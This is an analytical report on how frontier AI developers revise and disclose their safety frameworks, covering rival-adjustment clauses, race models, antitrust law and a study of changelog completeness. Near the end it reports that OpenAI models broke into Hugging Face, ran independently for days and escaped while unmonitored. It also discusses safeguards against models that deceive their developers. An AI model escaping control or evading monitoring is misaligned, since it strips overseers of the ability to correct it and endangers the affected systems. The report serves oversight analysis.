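*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new version, welcomes the promises to announce an adjustment and share supporting information, but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. It also suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This is an advantage of writing such exceptions down, because a company with an open way to relax a rule has less reason to reinterpret it quietly.

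Google DeepMind's provisions are looser. When deciding whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also treat its protection against theft as adequate if that protection is at least as strong as that of comparable models. Neither provision requires Google to publicly acknowledge doing so. Google does say it aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but that would not cover a case where Google had lowered a safeguard to a level it considered acceptable.

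Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires it to delay development only if it has a significant lead, which depends on how fast rivals progress, regardless of their safeguards. Even a competitor with excellent safeguards could therefore end Anthropic's duty to delay by catching up. Version 2.2 was closer to OpenAI's approach. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

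Rivals can estimate how capable Anthropic's public models are, but they cannot observe what Anthropic believes about its lead. Unless the company announces that its view has changed, other developers may assume that the promise to delay still holds after it has lapsed.

The differences matter most when several companies use such clauses at once. Suppose three developers' safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 60% of attempts at misuse. If OpenAI's rule applied to all three and its other conditions were met, the first two could weaken their safeguards to just above 60%, but the third could not go lower because it is already the weakest. Without that floor, all three could argue that another poorly protected model adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

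Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned rewrite in August, so OpenAI's clause may change. OpenAI expected to update the existing framework before any model became Critical, and the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards for that level. When Astra became Critical, OpenAI described the safeguards in a blog post instead. A rival that read only the framework would not learn what OpenAI now requires of its most dangerous model. Google DeepMind's provisions come from version 3.1, the latest listed in its *Frontier safety*.

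In the compliance document, OpenAI rules out deploying a model with unacceptable risk and makes no exception for what rivals do, which might limit how it could use the clause. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, so it could still take rivals into account.

### Guessing from a fast release

If a company does not announce its policy changes, its rivals have to infer them from its behaviour. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has relaxed its safety rules. A fast release is 90% likely if the company has relaxed them and 30% likely if it has not, since better tools or extra staff can also speed up a release. In 100 such situations, the rival would expect the following:

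| | Fast release | Slower release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has relaxed its rules | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Firm has not relaxed its rules | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

After a fast release, the rival's estimate of the chance that the firm relaxed its rules rises from 20% to 43%, because 18 of the 42 fast releases come from firms that relaxed theirs. After a slower release, the estimate falls to about 3%. Even after a fast release, it is still more likely than not that the firm kept its rules.

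If the firm always announced promptly when it relaxed its rules, the rival would not have to guess whether such a change explained the fast release. The rival would learn of any change from the announcement, and if there were none, it could conclude that something else explained the release.

Whether telling the rival makes anyone safer depends on how readily it would copy a weaker policy. Suppose it relaxes its own rules whenever it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the firm has done so. Without notice, it relaxes them after every fast release, or 42 times in 100, and in 24 of those cases the firm has not relaxed its own. With notice, it relaxes them only 20 times. But if the rival needs to be at least 50% sure, a fast release alone is never enough, so notice raises the number of times it relaxes its rules from zero to 20.

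Even when firms don't announce every change, the lack of an announcement is some evidence that a firm has not changed its rules. If firms promptly announce four in five relaxations, a firm that releases a model quickly and announces nothing has about a 13% chance of having relaxed its rules. Under California's 30-day rule, however, the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that a firm has made no change in the past month. A rival that sees a fast release may have to wait out the 30 days to rule out a recent change, and it may have released its own model by then.

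### Reassurance and imitation

The main argument for telling rivals is that it prevents mistaken reactions. If competitors wrongly believe a company has loosened its rules, they may cut their own safeguards to keep up. A company that still follows its old rules therefore has a strong interest in convincing competitors that it does. It can do so much more easily if it has a record of announcing every change, including embarrassing ones.

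Telling rivals about policy changes also makes reciprocity possible. Suppose two developers each decide to require outside testing as long as the other does. If one could drop the requirement secretly, the other would be paying for testing alone and might not find out for months. Knowing this, it might never adopt the requirement. Any plan for companies to slow down together would have the same problem, because each would need to know whether the others had changed the rules that hold back their releases.

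The argument against telling rivals is that a company that announces a weaker safety policy gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own. An executive who wants to drop an expensive test can point out that a respected competitor no longer requires it. The executive may persuade colleagues more easily with an official policy than with a rumour, and can also use the policy to answer critics.

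The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief scientist cited competitors' progress, not changes to their policies. Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models six weeks after Anthropic's change, but that doesn't show Meta was following Anthropic. A company that large may well have started drafting earlier.

Secrecy would not stop rivals from copying weaker safeguards, because they can test any public model and will notice if it gives dangerous help easily. They are much less likely to discover that a company has relaxed its internal security or stopped testing models that only its own staff use. Rivals therefore learn the most from being notified about these hidden changes, which makes such notice the most reassuring to them but also the most likely to give them a new excuse to relax their own practices.

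A developer can limit the damage by describing its actual safeguards as well as the change in its rules. For example, it might announce that outside testing is now optional but that it will still use outside testing for the next model. Under OpenAI's clause, a change in a rival's wording would not be enough to justify lower safeguards, because OpenAI has to confirm that the rival developed or released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It is harder to claim that protection is missing when the rival has listed the safeguards still in place.

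### What the race models predict

Some researchers have used game theory to ask whether openness makes a technology race more dangerous. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team wins. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers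 that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, everyone's ability is public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can keep its position by setting its safety level, s, at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e. If the teams are almost level, the leader can stay ahead only by taking almost no safety precautions.

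If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning only slightly, so neither team makes extreme cuts. In another case, each team knows its own ability but not its rival's. With two teams and e = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
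|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that information generally increases the danger, as do more teams and greater enmity. But AI companies know a good deal about their own abilities, so the second and third rows are the more relevant comparison. There, openness makes no difference when μ is 1 and adds about eight percentage points of risk when μ is 2. With less enmity, openness can reduce the risk. If e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78% when the teams know only their own abilities to 67% when they know everyone's.

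In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drop the assumption that a small lead guarantees a win. In their model, it only makes winning more likely. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. Teams that learn they are close together may take more risks, while teams that learn they are far apart may take fewer, so the overall effect of openness depends on the kind of race.

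These models are about knowledge of capabilities, so applying them to safety policies is an inference. The teams in them choose their safety levels without seeing one another's choices. Notice of a policy change reveals part of that choice, so a company can make its precautions depend on its rival's. Supporters of reciprocity want notice mainly because it makes this possible, but the models leave it out. Notice could lead companies to keep their safeguards or to abandon them together, depending on how they respond.

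The models apply more directly when a notice suggests that a developer has an AI system close to a threshold, because rivals may then conclude that the race is tighter than they thought. Publishing changes on a fixed schedule would reduce this danger.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on collusion, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that sets its policy independently and publishes it for everyone has made no agreement with its rivals. Customers, regulators and researchers also have good reasons to read the notice, so it would be hard to portray as a private signal to rivals. A legal duty to publish, such as California's, further strengthens the developer's position.

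Private exchanges between rivals are riskier. American courts usually judge exchanges of information by their effects on competition, and they are most suspicious when competitors share current or future plans for prices and output. A safety policy need not contain such plans, but if one company privately told another that it was dropping a test so that it could release a model in March, the second company could use that date to set its own release date.

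| Communication | Likely risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| A company publishes a change it has already made | Low |
| Companies share details of a security flaw with each other | Low, if they share only what they need to fix it |
| A company privately tells a rival about a rule change and a planned release date | High |
| Companies agree to hold back their models for six months | High, even if they do it for safety |

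A statement can be unlawful even if it is public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of using a public earnings call to invite its only rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had described how the company would raise prices if the rival cooperated. Valassis settled the case. The conditional clauses in safety frameworks are very different, since they concern safeguards and have a genuine public audience. A statement such as "we will delay our next model by three months if our main rival does the same" would be closer to an invitation to collude.

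Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price pressure would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down on safety grounds would be making a similar claim. Courts are more willing to consider whether an agreement improves products, which companies might argue about a specific safety test, but a general agreement to release less would be much harder to defend.

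A European case shows why regulators are also wary of private talks about safeguards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. In technical meetings, the carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. AI developers could make the same kind of agreement if they privately compared their safeguards and settled on the cheapest ones that the law allowed. Customers would be more likely to discover such an agreement if the companies published their policy changes.

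In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This would cover a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, but not a decision to make outside testing optional. The limit is sensible because other members may need to know about a flaw before attackers do, whereas they can learn about a policy change from a public notice.

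In a few cases, rivals might need more than the public version. If a developer changes a security rule because thieves have found a way around it, other companies could have the same weakness. The developer could send them a description of the weakness through the forum and leave out its release plans, prices and customers. Google already says its framework reviews draw on information shared through industry forums, and that it may inform outside organisations "to promote shared learning and coordinated risk mitigation".

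### Pacing the frontier together

Competition law became more important to this debate on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

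Each company can adopt the first step alone, but coordinating the pace means that competitors jointly limit what they do. A company may still slow down by itself. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. If OpenAI decided this independently, it raised no issue of collusion. It would have raised one if OpenAI had first asked Anthropic to hold back a model in return.

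Companies that want to coordinate have several legal routes.

- They can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter does not stop private parties from suing.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against competition claims for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.
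- Congress can write an exemption. It did so in 2015 for companies that share technical information about cyber threats, while keeping the ban on price-fixing.
- Companies can jointly ask lawmakers to slow all of them down. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition.

An exemption for policy notices could be much narrower than one for pacing. It might let developers send each other the full text of a changed safety rule on the day they adopt it, with a copy to a regulator, while banning any discussion of prices, customers or release dates. But companies can already publish that text without an exemption, so an exemption would mainly help them share the few details that are too dangerous to make public.

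An agreement on pace would need more than notice of policy changes, because a company could leave its written rules unchanged and still train a model faster than it had promised. The parties would need information about training runs and planned releases, which is what competition authorities least want rivals to exchange. The companies could instead give that information to a government body or an independent evaluator, which would tell the others only whether each company had kept to the agreed limits. Companies could still announce policy changes publicly, so that rivals would learn of a weaker rule without asking one another about it.

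## Whether published accounts show readers what changed

Most developers publish some account of what they changed when they revise a safety framework, but readers who rely on it will miss a lot. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment and checked each material change against the developer's own account. Developers described what had changed and in which direction for 36% of the changes. For another 34%, they disclosed only that they had changed something on the subject, and they left out the other 30%.

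Zhu re-examined the coding and published those percentages in a revised version of the study on 3 November 2026. In the original September version, accounts appeared to leave out 53% of the changes entirely. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how one counts vague mentions.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu traced twelve of the nineteen revisions. Eight came with a list or narrative of the changes, and the other four, all from xAI, came with no account of them. The main analysis leaves out Anthropic's five redlined revisions, its version 2.1, and Google DeepMind's version 2.0.

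For each revision, the procedure had four steps.

1. List every commitment in the old version. A sentence counts if the company or one of its officers promises to do something, intends to do it, or describes it as current practice. Definitions, descriptions of risks and other people's duties do not count.
2. Find the passage in the new version that governs the same thing, even if the company has moved or reworded it. Record whether the commitment is unchanged, stronger, weaker, gone or now in another document. Then look for new commitments.
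3. Decide whether each change is material. Rewording at the same strength is not, and neither is renumbering.
4. Ask whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment or its general subject without the direction or substance, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent.

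Only the company's own publications count as its account, not posts that employees write in a personal capacity, so Holden Karnofsky's long explanation of version 3.0 presumably did not affect Anthropic's score.

The twelve comparisons produced 710 entries. In the September coding, 174 of these were new and 536 were commitments from the older versions, 299 of which developers had materially changed.

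Zhu then calculates two rates for each revision:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate is more useful for a reader who has only the changelog, such as a journalist on a deadline, while the lenient rate is more useful for a researcher who will compare the two texts anyway and mainly needs to know where to look.

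### OpenAI's 2025 revision

When OpenAI replaced its beta framework with version 2 in April 2025, it published a changelog with twelve numbered items. Zhu coded the revision twice and got different results.

| | September coding | November coding |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 16 | 18 |
| Partly announced | 6 | 14 |
| Silent | 19 | 10 |
| All material changes | 41 | 42 |
| Strict rate | (19 + 6) ÷ 41 = 61% | (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 57% |
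| Lenient rate | 19 ÷ 41 = 46% | 10 ÷ 42 = 24% |

In both codings, readers of the changelog would not learn the direction or substance of more than half the changes, but the codings differ on how often the changelog gave any hint of a change. Across all eight revisions that came with an account, the two codings likewise produced similar strict rates (67% and 64%) but different lenient rates (53% and 30%).

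OpenAI was open about some weakenings, such as dropping persuasion and adding the clause on rivals' safeguards.

OpenAI was less open about its change on outside access. In the beta version, it had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that others could test its models in more depth. That promise is missing from version 2, and Zhu found no mention of its removal in any of the twelve items.

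Zhu also found no mention of a footnote about models that OpenAI derives from an existing one, for example by training a smaller model to imitate it. Under the footnote, a derived model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original was below the High threshold. In the beta version, OpenAI had promised to test as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability. The exemption may be sensible, but an outside tester would want to know about it.

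### Three changes in the developers' words

These changes show how differently developers can treat a weaker commitment.

| Framework | Old wording | New wording | What the developer announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors | That it was giving up commitments to pause on its own, and why |
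| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its capability levels |
| Meta, version 1.1, replaced in March 2025 | Covers models that "match or" exceed the frontier | Omits "match or" | Nothing |

Anthropic's change is by far the most important of the three, and also the easiest for readers to learn about. A silent change is therefore not necessarily serious, and every material change counts equally in the silent rate.

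Google DeepMind's wording defines when AI that speeds up AI research becomes dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Under the old wording, an outsider could argue that a doubling of the pace met the definition, but now Google can decide what "substantially" means and which years count as historical. The old definition also covered a model that "can" speed up research this much, while the new one covers only a model that has been used to do so. A reader told that Google had "sharpened" its definitions would probably expect the opposite of these changes.

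Meta's readers had neither an account nor a new version number to alert them.

### Replaced files

In the same replacement, Meta changed the condition under which it would refuse to release a model. The old text referred to help with "a catastrophic outcome" and the new one to help with "a threat scenario". Zhu classed both this change and the narrower scope as material.

The other edits in Meta's file show that it can be hard to judge whether a change is material. Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in one definition, which turned a complete list into a list of examples. Zhu did not count that as material, although another coder might have.

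Besides Meta, six developers replaced files without changing the label: Anthropic and Google DeepMind twice each, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic and xAI once each. None of their edits was material by Zhu's rules, but a few went beyond spelling. Magic updated the benchmark scores it used to justify its threshold for further testing, but did not change the threshold. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations that had helped identify the topics its biological weapons filter should cover.

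Zhu stored a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents. If a developer changes even one comma, the fingerprint changes, so anyone who saved it can later check whether the file is the same. But a monitor needs both versions of the file to see what changed. Zhu could not have found a replacement if a developer made it before anyone saved the original, so there may be more than nine replacements.

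A regulator could avoid this problem by keeping its own dated copy of every file. A developer could avoid it even more easily by giving every new file a new version number, including files that only fix a typo.

### Weaker and stronger commitments

Zhu classed 75% of the changes developers made to existing commitments as weakening them. This category includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document.

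The 75% leaves out new commitments, so it does not show that frameworks became weaker overall, let alone that they lost three-quarters of their force. In the September coding, developers weakened 229 commitments, strengthened 70 and added 174, so weakenings made up 48% of all material changes. Counting is also a poor way to judge whether a framework improved, because one rule on pausing can matter more than ten new commitments about paperwork.

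The figure also depends on the 54 mixed changes, which Zhu classes as weakenings. Without them, the share of weakenings would be about 70%. If they all counted as strengthenings instead, it would still be about 57%.

Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the difference nearly disappears. Developers mentioned weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they had weakened a commitment.

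Microsoft's 2026 revision contains a typical example. Microsoft used to repeat its deeper tests of a model at least every six months, but now repeats them only if the model's risks change materially, for instance because of significant further training. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the cadence" to match emerging industry standards. Someone reading quickly would not learn from this that Microsoft had dropped the fixed schedule, though a careful reader would know to look up the new one.

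### Lists, essays and redlines

Readers did not reliably learn more from longer explanations. In the September coding, they could not fully identify 73% of the changes in version 3.0 from Anthropic's 14,274-word account. For version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company described in 358 words, the figure was 56%.

Zhu argues that lists inform readers better than narratives because they deal with changes one at a time. In September, the strict rate was 63% for the five revisions with lists and 74% for the three with narratives. But chance could explain the gap, since four of the 56 ways to pick three revisions out of eight (about 7%) would produce a difference at least this large. On the lenient reading, lists and narratives scored almost the same.

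The number of items in a list is also a poor guide to the strict rate. Microsoft published six items for 21 material changes and OpenAI published twelve for 41, nearly the same ratio, but the strict rate was 81% for Microsoft and 61% for OpenAI. The content of the items presumably mattered more than their number, so a rule that required a list without specifying its contents might achieve little.

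Both rates count changes that the developer's account fails to identify. Because a redline marks every edit, Zhu scored all five of Anthropic's redlined revisions as zero without tracing them. This is partly circular, as Zhu acknowledges, because a redline does not show which edits matter or whether they weaken a commitment.

For the November version, Zhu also traced one redline, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Two of the five changes had no stated direction. If those two counted as partly announced, as they would in an ordinary changelog, the revision would score 40% on the strict reading and zero on the lenient one.

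When a revision is this short, readers can work out the direction of a change from the marked text. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have marked almost everything. Comparing zero for small revisions with 64% for larger ones therefore exaggerates how much redlines help.

### How reliable the figures are

The study's biggest weakness is that one person designed the rules, expected to find silent changes and made the final decisions. A language model did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, changing one. In September, Zhu identified the model as a member of the Claude family, which Anthropic makes, so Anthropic's own product helped to assess its policy. There is no sign that this favoured Anthropic, but a second model from another developer would have been a useful check.

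Zhu's review reclassified 54 entries. Of these, 46 moved from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate and left the strict rate unchanged. The other eight moved from announced to partly announced, which raised the strict rate, although Zhu wrote in September that the corrections ran against the strict finding.

The November version adds three fresh runs of the coding and a blind recoding of 249 disputed entries. The only independent coders were again language models. Zhu measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

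α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For whether developers had announced a change, alpha was about 0.85 across all entries, but between 0.60 and 0.71 on the entries where coders had to choose between announced, partly announced and silent. Klaus Krippendorff recommends at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones, so the individual classifications are tentative at best. Language models may also make the same mistakes as each other, which would raise their agreement without making the classifications more accurate.

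This explains why the lenient rate changed so much between September and November. The strict rate is probably more dependable because coders did not have to distinguish a vague mention from no mention, though they still had to decide when an announcement was clear enough.

The strict rate also depends on the unit counted. If a developer announces one broad change and a coder splits it into three commitments, two of them may look unannounced. Zhu tested this in September by counting sections of a framework instead of commitments. Under a generous rule, where a section passed if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%. Under a second rule, where a section failed if more than half its changes were silent or partly announced, the rate was 66%.

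The sample is also small, since only eight revisions from six developers had a list or narrative to assess. Three of them, Anthropic's versions 2.0 and 3.0 and Meta's version 2, supplied 63% of the changes in the September coding. Naver's older framework was publicly available only as a summary in English, so some commitments that Zhu counted as new may have existed before.

The rates also leave out xAI, which published no account. If Zhu had counted xAI's 90 material changes as silent, the September strict rate would have been 73% instead of 67%. Leaving out xAI, the worst performer, makes the industry look better, which is the opposite of the effect of leaving out Anthropic's redlines.

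Nobody has applied the same method to other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Banks revising their risk policies or hospitals revising their safety procedures might do no better. A comparison would help show whether AI developers are unusually secretive or whether people in general write poor changelogs.

The study cannot show that anyone hid anything. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that specialists involved in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger each saw only part of the problem. People who write a changelog may likewise list the changes they meant to make and overlook the side effects. The other explanation is that companies may advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen.

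In September, Zhu thought the second explanation fitted better because developers more often left weakenings unmentioned. The November figures give that view less support. A company that wanted to hide a weakening could leave it out, but developers left out weakenings only slightly more often than strengthenings. The figures do not rule out intent, because vague wording can also hide a weakening.

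Zhu has published the files, the codes and the reason for each code, and promises to record corrections publicly. A developer that disagrees with a classification can therefore point to a sentence it thinks Zhu missed.

### Before and after California's law

Accounts of revisions did not become clearer after California's duty to publish and justify material changes began on 1 January 2026. In the September coding, the strict rate was 61% for the three revisions before that date and 71% for the five after it. The lenient rate rose from 50% to 55%.

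This does not show that the law made notices worse, because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 57% to 73%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 73% to 56%. Each company's rate was higher when it used a list than when it used a narrative, whether the list came before or after the date. With so few revisions, one company's choice of format can change the overall result.

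The law might also have improved how developers explain their reasons, which Zhu did not measure. California requires a justification, but a developer could give a much better one and still score badly for failing to say what it changed. Several of the later revisions are also to voluntary frameworks, which the duty may not cover if the company has a separate compliance document.

The comparison gives some reason to doubt that a duty to justify changes is enough to make them easy to find. A better test would compare several revisions of the same legal documents under the same rule, but those revisions will take years to accumulate.

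### What a grade can miss

Readers who don't have time to read a changelog may rely on published scores instead. These usually rate how good a framework is on a particular date, not whether the developer told anyone what it had changed.

Stelling and colleagues gave 780 scores, one for each framework on each of their criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, which shows a developer what it could realistically improve. But the scores measure whether a commitment is in the text, so readers can't use them to tell whether a company disclosed removing one.

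The researchers discuss commitments that had become weaker and note that, without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Scoring the old and new versions of every framework would show only whether the text had improved. The researchers would still have to read the developer's account to find out whether it was honest about the change.

For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. They gave Anthropic a B− on frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. They also noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Reviewers can therefore catch a prominent retreat in this kind of assessment, particularly when they remember the old policy.

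An average grade can hide smaller changes. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ in this edition, and the index credited its framework with more detail on identifying risks. Zhu counted 57 new commitments in that framework, but readers who saw only the better grade would not have known that Meta had also replaced its rule against releasing high-risk models.

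Grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published the index in July, so the grades could not reflect changes made after the cutoff. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonest answers on 30 June, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research again on 8 July.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers therefore have reason to read the reviewers' comments as well as their grades, though anyone can check the weakened pledges against the companies' own documents.

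Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which did not, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models openly. It argued that businesses using such models can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not apply to the complaint about frameworks. According to the index, Mistral had not published a framework and therefore had no revisions to announce.

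## What late or unclear notice has led to

In five disputes between May 2025 and August 2026, outsiders could not tell which safety rule a developer was following, what the rule meant or why it had changed. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on any of these disputes. Earlier notice would have prevented some of the confusion, but much of it came from vague wording or from facts that only the company knew.

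### Anthropic's security rule before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published version 2.2 of its safety policy on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. The company could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, which include a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. The earlier version of the policy required the standard to protect against theft by Anthropic's own employees. Version 2.2 no longer required this for employees with any access to "systems that process model weights".

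Anthropic marked the change in a redline and described it as minor. It argued that model theft adds little to the risk of amateurs making biological or chemical weapons, and that the risk from AI able to do a junior researcher's job does not depend on theft. Critics answered that a model might be stolen for its commercial value and could then spread widely. They also thought a stolen model that can do research could speed up a less careful developer's work.

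People could debate the merits of the change because Anthropic had published it and its reasons. But they could not tell how many employees the exception covered, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covered everything except a tightly restricted interface, the exception might apply to much of the technical staff.

They also could not tell whether Anthropic had met the old standard while it applied. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company decided it could not rule out needing it. If Anthropic decided this before 14 May and its security met only the new standard, it had broken its own policy. It may equally have complied, for example by using temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. Or it may have decided after 14 May, only about a week before release. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly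 which of these happened, or why it changed the rule that week.

A 30-day wait for weakened commitments would have kept the old standard in force until 13 June. Anthropic would have had to meet that standard on 22 May or postpone the release. Someone independent would still have had to inspect the company's security and the date of its decision to show outsiders whether it had complied before 14 May.

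### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating triggers several protections. If OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, these include safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

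In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was inadequate for this purpose because it did not check the model's activity in real time. OpenAI added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

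The Midas Project alleged that the release violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan describes a public accusation and does not mention a formal complaint to the state. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also found the wording clear.

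Even people who accepted OpenAI's interpretation could not check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test or threshold for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested it had become more autonomous on long tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

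The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) pointed out that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the condition OpenAI had described in February. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

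This shows the danger of making a safeguard depend on an ability that the developer cannot measure well. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards in February, since the July models were newer and more capable.

OpenAI's clarification was still missing from the numbered framework in early December, ten months after the release. Someone who reads only the framework may therefore think the safeguards apply to every High model. The document OpenAI has used since 28 May to comply with California's SB 53 does not contain the disputed rule, so The Midas Project would probably find it harder to make the same accusation under that law about a newer model.

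### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google announced "a major upgrade" to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems in science and engineering (Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

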